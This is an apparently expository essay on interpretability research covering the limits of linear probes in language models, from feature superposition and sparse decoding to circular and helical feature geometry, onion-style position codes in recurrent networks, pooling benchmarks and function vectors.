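The lower bound is for the worst possible input, in which the features that interfere most are all present and push the score in the same direction. Most inputs produce less interference. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) assumes random feature directions and fixes in advance which features are present. The interference terms then have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(k/d), compared with about k/√d if they all have the same sign.

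As a result, the number of dimensions that linear reading needs falls to about k·log m, which is also linear in k. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

For a million features with 100 present, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. That is still more than 4,096, but the guarantee covers all million features at once, and a researcher usually wants to read only one.

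The next table shows estimates of how well a single probe would do in 4,096 dimensions. The estimates assume that the interference is normally distributed with standard deviation √(k/d), that every present feature has a strength of 1, and that the probe uses a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy is for a test in which half of the inputs contain the feature.

| Features present | Typical interference | Accuracy of one probe | False alarms from a million probes |
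|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 99.9% | 700 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 97% | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 84% | 156,000 |

With 100 features present, a million probes would produce about 700 false positives in total, even though each probe would look almost perfect when tested on its own. On these assumptions, interference would seriously reduce the accuracy of a probe for a feature of ordinary strength only if many hundreds of features were present at once.

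Faint features are more vulnerable to interference. In Vompa's derivation, the variance of the interference is the sum of the other features' squared strengths, divided by d. If a feature is a tenth as strong as each of 100 others, a probe for it would be right only about 63% of the time. A trained probe could do better if a few very strong features caused most of the interference, because it could learn a direction perpendicular to them.

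### New combinations of features

A linear probe can also classify its training data perfectly but fail when the same features occur in a new combination. In the smallest example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, three features with strengths between 0 and 1 share two dimensions, and at most two are present at once. The probe has to detect whether z₁, the strength of feature 1, is above one half. The training data combine feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3.

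Suppose that the three directions are 120° apart and that the first is twice as long as the other two. The only linear probe that fits the training data perfectly then computes

z₁ − z₃/2

and compares it with one half. In training, the second term does no harm, because z₁ is 0 whenever feature 3 is present. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the probe's score for z₁ is too low, and it misses half of the cases in which z₁ is above one half. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which agrees with the paper's general formula.

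Adding the missing combination to the training data would not fully solve the problem. The score z₁ − z₂/2 works for features 1 and 3 together but fails for 1 and 2. The larger of the two scores gives the right answer for every pair, but taking the larger is non-linear, and no single linear probe can do the same.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran larger simulations, with 10 features present out of as many as 10,000. In training, feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the list, and in testing only with features from the other half. They compared linear probes with a sparse decoder called FISTA, which works on each activation vector x separately. Given a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions, called a dictionary, FISTA looks for the feature strengths h that minimize

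½‖x − Wh‖² + λ·Σ|hᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the chosen features rebuild the activations. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

When FISTA used the true dictionary, a linear classifier trained on its output detected whether z₁ was above one half with about 97% accuracy on new combinations, for every number of features tested. A linear probe on the activations reached about 83%, where guessing gives about 50%. In another run, with 100 features, the linear probe reached only 68%.

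The linear probes did far worse at recovering all the features. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between their readings and the true strengths was only 0.07, compared with at least 0.95 for FISTA with the true dictionary. The probes did this badly even on familiar combinations, partly because there were more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that if m uncorrelated features with equal variance share d dimensions, linear readings can explain at most d/m of their variance on average. For 100 features in 47 dimensions, one of the paper's settings, that is 47%. A shortage of data may also have contributed, because most of the 10,000 features occurred only a handful of times in the 5,000 training examples.

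### When the dictionary is unknown

These simulations show that activations can contain features that a sparse decoder recovers and linear probes mostly miss. But the decoder used the true dictionary, which nobody has for a real network. Researchers have to learn one from the activations, for instance by alternating between estimating the feature strengths and adjusting the directions. Control tasks are designed to test whether a probe has learned the task itself, which is less of a concern with dictionary learning than with a strong probe because dictionary learning uses no labels.

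A dictionary learned in this way gave about 92% accuracy on new combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With 10,000 features, the correlation with the true strengths fell to about 0.3, and the method did worse than the linear probe at detecting z₁.

Sparse autoencoders usually did even worse. They learn a dictionary and an encoder that estimates all the feature strengths in a single pass. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, the results barely improved, so the main problem was the dictionary. With 5,000 features, the learned directions averaged a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. One type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of its strongest features, reached 0.93 with 100 features but lost this advantage at larger sizes. A feature missing from an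 autoencoder's dictionary may therefore still be present in the network.

The researchers also tried the methods on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets, including Amazon review sentiment and news article topics. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Linear probe on activations | FISTA with a learned dictionary | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
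| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.38 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 95.79 | 94.63 |

Sparse decoding improved on the linear probe by less than 0.2 points in both models, so there is only weak evidence that crowding affected these features. Most of them are broad properties of a text that linear probes already read well, so we can infer little from this result about faint or rare ones. The test also included no new combinations, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. So nobody has shown that the failure in the simulations also occurs in language models.

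### How crowded real features are

The simulated features were mostly independent, but the features of real text are correlated, which can make linear reading easier. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The autoencoders stored "December" and "Christmas", which often occur together, along similar directions, so interference from one word strengthened the signal for the other and helped to reconstruct it.

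If the features vary together so closely that all their variation fits into d dimensions, linear probes can read every feature perfectly, even when there are many more than d features. Real text only comes close to this. Prieto and colleagues found such arrangements mainly when the compression was strong or when training penalized large weights. In a simpler test with 12 correlated features, ReLU autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions used the linear arrangement, while those with six to ten used pairs of opposite directions that need a ReLU to read.

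A probe that uses correlations between features is less reliable when those correlations don't hold. For example, a probe that detects "Christmas" partly from "December" will be less accurate on "Christmas in July", Vompa's example of an unusual combination. High accuracy on ordinary text can hide this weakness.

Interference probably seldom prevents a linear probe from reading a strong, common feature in familiar kinds of text. It is more likely to do so for faint features and unusual combinations of features. Checking this directly would require counting the features present at once in a large language model and measuring their strength, which again requires a dictionary that researchers can trust.

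### Whether a network can use what a linear probe can't read

One could object that such features don't matter, because the network's own layers also read their input linearly. If no linear probe can read a feature, perhaps the network can't use it either.

This is correct for a single neuron. Garg and colleagues prove that their lower bound for yes-or-no features still holds if an offset and a ReLU, or any other increasing function, follow the linear step. An increasing function never reverses the order of two scores. So if a neuron's output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the neuron's weights already form a successful linear probe.

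But several neurons can do together what none of them can do alone. In the one-dimensional example, no threshold on x reads f₂, but six ReLU neurons are enough:

f₂ = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(x − 4) + ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6)

If an MLP computed this sum, a linear probe would find f₂ one layer later, or sooner in the MLP's hidden neurons. Both places are therefore worth probing after a linear probe fails on the residual stream.

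A transformer could also spread the decoding over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do step-by-step sparse decoding similar to FISTA, but notes that nobody knows how much language models use this ability.

A network may also use a feature without reading it separately. If the later layers need only the number x, they can pass it on with a single weight. Intervening on f₁ would then change the output, correctly showing that f₁ matters, although no part of the network distinguishes f₁ from the other two features. A later layer could also combine a weak signal with other evidence to make slightly better predictions, even if a probe reading the same signal is only 63% accurate and of little use to a researcher.

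To show that this happens in a real language model, researchers would need to find a feature that a sparse decoder can read but linear probes cannot, and then intervene along its dictionary direction to show that the network uses it. The experiments on Pythia and Gemma did not include such an intervention.

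## Weekdays, numbers and token positions, stored on circles, spirals and shells

Some networks seem to store the days of the week on a circle, numbers on a spiral, and the order of tokens in the lengths of vectors. These cases would contradict the premise of the argument about failed probes, which is that networks store every feature they use as a direction. Crowded layers are consistent with that premise, because each feature in them still has a direction, even if no linear probe can read it.

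The circle is the simplest of these shapes, and it shows how much a probe's success can depend on what the researcher trains it to predict.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that it stores day k of the week, from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, at the point

x(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The days are then evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51° apart.

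A linear classifier can pick out any single day. For example, the dot product of a day's point with Wednesday's point is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the rest. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Wednesday from the other days.

A researcher might instead ask a linear probe for the index k. The best linear prediction is

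3 − cos(2πk/7) − 2.08·sin(2πk/7)

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The largest errors are for Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the index. The average squared error is 1.34 and the variance of the index is 4, so R² = 1 − 1.34/4 = 0.66.

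A linear probe can't separate even-numbered days from odd-numbered ones. A line cuts the circle into two arcs of consecutive days, but even and odd days alternate around the circle except between Sunday and Monday. The best line classifies five of the seven days correctly.

Polynomial probes, the family that Lee and Kondor derived from symmetry, do better as their degree rises:

| Target | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
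|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen day | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Index (R²) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Even or odd index | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

So from the same activations, a researcher could conclude that the layer represents the day linearly, only partly, or not at all. The failure on even and odd indices is not evidence of whether the layer represents the day, because the point on the circle determines the day completely. A linear probe that predicts the point's two coordinates instead of the index also succeeds perfectly, and researchers measure such circles this way in practice.

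### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. To rule out pairs of simpler features that only look like one two-dimensional feature, they call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog.

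They searched with sparse autoencoders, which activate only a few directions at a time and so need many similar directions to rebuild points around a circle. They therefore grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes on how hard they were to split. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

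To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to that day's point on the circle. They then moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. Since the rest of the vector was the same for every prompt, two dimensions were enough to represent the day. In Mistral,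 they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The circle the autoencoder found worked nearly as well as the fitted one and transferred better between layers. When the researchers applied a map fitted at layer 8 to layer 6, the intervention had a strong effect with the autoencoder's circle but almost none with the fitted one. This makes it less likely that the circle is a product of the fitting.

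*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, presumably as 8 + 6 = 14, and converts the sum back to a point on the month circle in its late layers. The same 28 MLP neurons do the addition for months, weekdays and hours. So the model apparently doesn't add two days to Monday by rotating the weekday circle two steps, though that would be the obvious method. This is compatible with the interventions, which show that the model uses the circle to identify the day named in the prompt, but don't show how it calculates from there.

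### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously, which would make it hard to describe as a set of separate directions.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. The effect was weakest in seven bands, one per day, that ran outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel.

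The time of day was stored separately from the weekday. In prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, naming a time moved the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as naming a time did. In prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance along the direction for "early" and "late", outside the plane, changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

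Gupta and colleagues looked for other inputs that might fill the gaps between the days. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation along the line from one day towards the centre, and rarely into the space between the two days. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations fell into seven separate clusters.

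These results make the weekday circle a weaker counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. If the model uses only seven positions, they can be described as seven ordinary features, one per day, whose directions overlap because they share a plane. Normally only one is present at a time, so they interfere little, and each can be detected with a threshold like the 0.8 above. The calendar order would then need a separate explanation, which could be that neighbouring days are correlated in the training text.

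The conclusion may not extend beyond weekdays. Gupta and colleagues note that days are already discrete, and they left continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces.

### Numbers as a line and several clocks

Numbers have more than seven values, and models have to do more with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a weighted sum of the following functions:

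a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a line. Each T gives a circle, which the representation goes around once each time the number increases by T. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral, or helix, and the paper calls the version with four circles a generalized helix.

For the number 37, the clock with T = 10 is at seven tenths of a turn, which gives the last digit, and the clock with T = 2 is at half a turn, which marks an odd number. Adding 25 turns the T = 10 clock by half a turn, to 2, and the T = 2 clock by half a turn, to "even". The T = 100 clock moves from 37 to 62. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the T = 100 clock but 36° apart on the T = 10 clock, so a combination of clocks can tolerate more noise than one clock or a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is why models use them.

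They tested the description by replacing a number's activations in GPT-J with fitted values. Each run started with the wrong number in the prompt, and the table shows how much each replacement raised the model's score for the right answer.

| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
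| Polynomial in a, up to a⁹ | 3.09 |

The helix recovers most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything. But the helix is still incomplete, since the principal components did better at dividing by 5 and ignoring the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0.

It is also unclear exactly how the model adds the angles that represent two numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads move the numbers' helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Adding angles requires products such as cos(a)·cos(b), and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model computes them.

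The helix is an unusual counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis because a linear probe can read so much from it. The line gives the number's size. For whole numbers, cos(πa) is 1 if a is even and −1 if it is odd, so a single direction separates even numbers from odd ones, unlike on the weekday circle. A linear classifier can also pick out any chosen last digit. A linear probe for size would succeed and might mislead a researcher into thinking that the model adds numbers by moving along a line, although the table shows that the line contributes little beyond the circles.

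### Counting characters in a line

The same mistake is possible in a much larger model. Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model must count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025).

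A linear probe after the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, that would normally be enough to call the count linearly represented. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. Replacing the activations' component in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Removing that component had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break.

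A straight line would serve the model badly because of the way attention compares two quantities. An attention head multiplies two vectors through a matrix to get a score. If the character count lay on a straight line, then for any given line width the score would rise or fall steadily with the count. It could never peak just before the end of the line, where the model needs it to. On a circle, the score can be

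cos(angle of the count − angle of the width + offset)

which peaks at whatever distance from the end the offset sets. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width in this way. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

The researchers first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress with a sparse dictionary, which found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. Neighbouring features overlap, and two or three of them at a time closely reconstruct the curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A defender of the strong form could still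 describe the count as a set of directions, but that description is longer and makes the comparison between count and width harder to see.

### Linear in a wider sense

The usual reply to circles and curves is that they are still linear in the sense that matters. Chris Olah made it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in response to Engels and colleagues. He admitted that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second much deeper, and states it as two properties:

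- **Composition as addition:** the network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** making a feature's vector longer or shorter changes how strongly the feature is present, without changing what it means.

A feature may occupy a plane or a larger space, as long as its meaning depends on the vector's angle and its strength on the vector's length. Each point on the weekday circle defines a ray from the centre, and every point on the Tuesday ray means Tuesday.

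The evidence on weekdays fits this well. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. In Llama, sentences that left the day less certain gave points closer to the centre. The radius was 21% to 27% smaller when the sentence was evenly split between two days than when the day was certain. Olah also proposed a test for whether a feature is multidimensional. If midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues' results on the time of day count against a continuous feature in Llama.

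Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction, and a later version of their paper describes the circles as linear, because they lie in a low-dimensional space, but not one-dimensional. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. But its definition allows a feature to have several coordinates, and the two coordinates of a weekday's point easily satisfy it, so the definition also counts the weekday circle as linear.

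The wider definition preserves the premise but weakens the inference from a failed probe. A linear probe should still find a property that corresponds to a ray, such as "it is Tuesday". But the day's index and whether that index is even are also functions of the feature, and linear probes for them fail. A failed probe therefore shows only that the layer has no ray for the property, which may still be part of a larger feature.

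### Token positions stored by size

Olah's second property rules out a code in which a vector's meaning depends on its length. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found such a code in small networks.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single vector, its state. The networks in this experiment were gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of each new input enters the state. Their task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, each network received its previous output as input. Networks with only 48 or 64 dimensions repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

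In these small networks, the gates close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In a simplified version from the paper, each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the vectors of the first three tokens, the state is

h = e₁ + 0.4·e₂ + 0.16·e₃

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token that dominates the state, subtracts its vector and continues with what remains. The paper calls this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The one-neuron layer with three features worked much the same way, with scales of 4, 2 and 1.

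No linear probe can tell from such a state whether the second token is "a". Let w(a) and w(b) be the scores that the probe gives to the vectors of the tokens "a" and "b". It has to score the sequence "b, a" higher than both "a, b" and "b, b":

w(b) + 0.4·w(a) > w(a) + 0.4·w(b), which requires w(b) > w(a)

w(b) + 0.4·w(a) > w(b) + 0.4·w(b), which requires w(a) > w(b)

Both can't be true, however many dimensions the state has.

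Csordás and colleagues used interventions to test three accounts of the trained networks. For the first, they searched for a separate linear subspace for each position and swapped its contents with those from another sequence. For the second, they used a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. For the third, they replaced a token by subtracting its vector and adding the new token's vector, scaling both by an amount that depends on the position. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

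| Dimensions | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the intervention by scale works on the small networks. It also works on the large ones, even though they have a linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because the gates in large networks also close in order, and differently scaled channels can imitate that. So the intervention's success doesn't by itself show that a network stores positions by size. The evidence that the small networks do is that it works on them and both linear interventions fail.

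A linear probe trained to recover the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional state was right 1% of the time, and a small neural network was right 4% of the time. These scores must count whole sequences, since random guesses would get one token in 30 right, or about 3%. The probes may therefore well have learned something about single tokens. A probe that reads and removes tokens one by one reached 97%.

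A researcher who tried only the two standard probes would probably have concluded that most of the sequence was missing, although the network repeats it almost perfectly. So a failed non-linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent either. A large enough neural probe could in principle learn to peel, but this one did not.

The onion code satisfies Olah's first property, because tokens combine by addition, but it violates the second. Shrinking the vector for "a" from length 1 to 0.4 changes "a in first place" into "a in second place" instead of giving a weaker "a". If "a in second place" is treated as a separate feature with a shorter vector, then the features for all nine positions of "a" have the same direction and differ only in length, so a researcher can't tell from the direction alone which feature is present.

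This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis if that form covers every network, but it is weak evidence about large language models. The onion code is useful mainly for reading items back in order, and larger networks used linear codes instead. Small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input also used linear codes, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from those with 64 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn codes like the onion code because they must fit so many features into the residual stream, but they did not test this.

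### Working out an unknown storage format

A linear probe still works well on a feature stored as the size of an activation if the size always grows with the feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a gravity network with a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear regression from that neuron to the distance has an R² of 0.94, and a threshold on the activation separates near from far perfectly. A linear probe can fail when the feature depends on how far the activation is from zero in either direction.

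A small network that circulated as an interpretability puzzle in 2026 stores a feature this way. A language model first converts a short text into 384 numbers, which the network passes through several layers to answer eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions food, a person or a country. It answers each correctly more than 95% of the time. The task was to find which feature the 64-neuron second layer doesn't store linearly, and how it stores it instead.

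One solver began by training a linear and a non-linear probe for every feature. For seven of them, both had an AUC, the same measure as AUROC, of about 0.99. For "country", the linear probe had 0.487, about chance, and the non-linear probe 0.987. The solver then tried explanations from the simplest to the most complicated:

1. **A combination of other features.** The solver compared "country" with the XOR, AND and OR of every pair of the other seven. The best of these 63 combinations matched it 51.2% of the time, so it was not another case like colour in Othello-GPT.
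2. **A single cluster.** Assigning each text to the nearer of the two class averages gave 49.5% accuracy.
3. **The length of the vector.** Texts that mention a country had shorter activation vectors. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.79, which is too much for chance but too little for the whole answer.
4. **A quadratic surface.** A probe that could also use squares and products of the first eight principal components reached 0.973.

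The quadratic probe's weights on squares and products form a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors are the directions along which squared distance affects the score. One eigenvalue was negative and more than three times as large in magnitude as any other, so the score for "country" fell as a text moved away from zero in either direction along that eigenvector. The eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe for "food". The solver then squared the food probe's score, and the result predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

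In simplified form, the layer gives each text one of four positions on the food axis:

| | Food | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Country | +1 | −1 |
| No country | +2 | −2 |

The sign shows whether the text mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. The two positions for text that mentions a country average to 0, as do the two for text that doesn't, so a linear probe for "country" fails as it does for XOR. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer can recover the distance, as in the formula for Othello colours, which gives "country" its own direction.

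The last step of the argument about failed probes also fails here. The non-linear probe succeeded because the information about country is in how strongly the food axis responds. It didn't combine simpler features in the way that the probe for Othello colours probably did. Food and country are independent in the data, so knowing whether a text mentions food doesn't help to identify the country. One could call the strength of the response a feature, but it would just be "country" under another name.

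The network had 64 neurons and only eight features, so it seems unlikely to have been short of directions, although the solver took the shared axis as a sign that it was. Whoever made the puzzle probably arranged for the features to share an axis. The network therefore shows that such codes can exist and that researchers can decipher them, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Training can be made to produce them. The solver built a second network and trained it against a linear classifier used throughout training to detect "country" from the network's activations. On the trained network, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.519 and a non-linear probe had an AUC of 0.974. The activations for texts that mention a country formed two separate clumps, with those for other texts between them. The solver had not specified this arrangement.

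## Function vectors, hard syntax and rare relations, where every probe fails

In the puzzle network, a linear probe for "country" did no better than chance, but a non-linear probe found the feature easily. If a feature were missing, both should fail. It is therefore most plausible to infer that a feature is missing when non-linear probes fail too, as they do for some features of ordinary language models. In several of these cases, we can check the inference against separate evidence about whether the information is there.

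### Causation and contrast in long passages

Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, probed Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B for 17 concepts in passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens. A probe needs one vector per passage, so the researcher has to combine all the token vectors or choose one of them, which is called pooling. Agarwal compared 19 pooling methods.

The average AUROC was 0.96 for planning and 0.95 for code documentation, but every pooling method failed for causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation. The average was 0.39 for causation and 0.41 for contrast, hedging and legal formality, where guessing gives 0.5. Small neural networks scored between 0.008 and 0.18 lower than the linear probes. Agarwal contradicts this for legal formality and negation by also listing them among the concepts on which the neural networks did clearly better in two of the models,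 so the evidence is clearer for causation, contrast and hedging. Agarwal concludes that the hard concepts are "representation-limited", meaning that the layer doesn't represent them well enough for any pooling method to help much.

This is hard to accept given how Agarwal built the dataset. The negative examples for causation are the positive passages rewritten without words that mark a cause, such as "because", so a simple word search could tell the two groups apart. The residual stream at each token starts as an embedding of that token, so a probe at the word "because" could surely identify it, at least in the early layers.

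Pooling could easily hide a word that signals causation. If 2 of 400 tokens carry the signal, averaging shrinks it to 1/200 of its size. Topic affects nearly all the tokens, so averaging hardly weakens it. The probe then has to detect a tiny difference in causation among large differences in topic.

Scores below 0.5 need another explanation, because a probe that finds nothing should score about 0.5. The most likely cause is that the two versions of a passage have the same topic but opposite labels. Agarwal trained each probe on four fifths of the passages and tested it on the rest. If one version was in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that had memorized the topic would mislabel the test version. A more flexible probe would memorize more and do worse, as the neural networks did. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split would test this explanation.

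The choice of tokens made a large difference for concepts of moderate difficulty, such as toxicity and frustration. On these, the top-ranked pooling method, which averages each quarter of the passage and then averages the four results, beat the common practice of using only the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. For a long passage, this method is almost the same as a plain average, so its reported lead of 0.01 over the plain average is hard to explain.

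Probes on the first token's vector had an average AUROC of 0.50 over all 17 concepts. These models process text from left to right, so that vector contains no information about the rest of the passage. A researcher who probed only the first token would conclude that the models represent none of the concepts, including those that other probes detected with an AUROC of 0.96.

How the direction was found mattered even more than pooling. Across all concepts and pooling methods, subtracting the average negative example from the average positive one gave an AUROC of 0.74, while the representation engineering method gave 0.59.

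### Companies and their chief executives

In 2024 Hernandez and colleagues studied how language models recall facts, such as who runs a company. They asked whether one linear map could turn the model's vector s for the subject of a question into its vector o for the answer:

o ≈ W·s + b

They estimated W and b from how the model processed a few examples, then tested the map on other subjects. This worked for many relations. For others, such as that between a company and its chief executive, they found no accurate map, although the models often answered correctly.

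In 2025, Merullo and colleagues connected this to training data. An accurate map appeared reliably once a relation's subjects and answers had occurred together in the training text about one thousand times for GPT-J, two thousand for OLMo-7B and four thousand for the smaller OLMo-1B. Rarer relations sometimes had an accurate map too. This suggests that a model needs many examples to form a map shared by a whole relation, and that it may store rarer pairs one by one, though a correlation with frequency can't show how it stores them.

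The map's failure means that no single linear rule leads from every company to its executive. The executive's name may still be present. A language model's output layer is linear, so whenever the model is about to write the correct name, a linear readout finds it at the last layer.

### Steering without a readable answer

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task when researchers add it to the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a synonym, in six models. To compute a vector, Nadaf took 15 questions and compared the activations at the last token with and without five worked examples in the prompt:

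v = average activations with examples − average activations without examples

Adding a multiple of v to the activations for a bare question often makes the model answer as if it had seen the examples. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the layer and strength that worked best, this raised average accuracy on capitals across eight wordings of the question from 8% to 67%. Accuracy with the best wording reached 88%.

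Nadaf then tried to read the answers from the activations for bare questions, without adding the vector. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, applied the model's own output layer to earlier layers as well as the last one. A variant, the tuned lens, first rescaled and shifted each entry of the activations to make them more like those of the last layer. The third decoder was a neural network with 1,024 hidden units. To count as successful, a decoder had to place the correct token among its top ten for at least 10% of the questions. The neural network also had to beat a copy trained on shuffled answers by five percentage points.

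| Simplest decoder that worked | Pairs of model and task |
|---|---|
| Output layer | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Neural network | 5 |
| None | 5 |

Steering worked in all five pairs that no decoder could read. Three of these pairs are the colours of objects in different models, and the other two are synonyms and first letters of words, in one model each.

None of these decoders is an ordinary linear probe. The output layer is linear, but it uses only the directions from which the model predicts tokens, while a trained probe can learn any direction. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that the output layer decoded no correct answers in the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B for any of five kinds of question, while a trained linear classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer. In Nadaf's work, some answers were decoded only by the neural network. Nadaf describes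 these answers as non-linearly encoded, but a trained linear probe might have decoded them too.

### Tasks and answers

The decoders read runs without the vector, and in those runs Llama named the correct capital only 8% of the time. For most countries, there may have been no answer to find. The five unreadable pairs therefore don't show that one can steer a model to an answer it doesn't represent. The vector may set the task, and later layers may then compute the answer.

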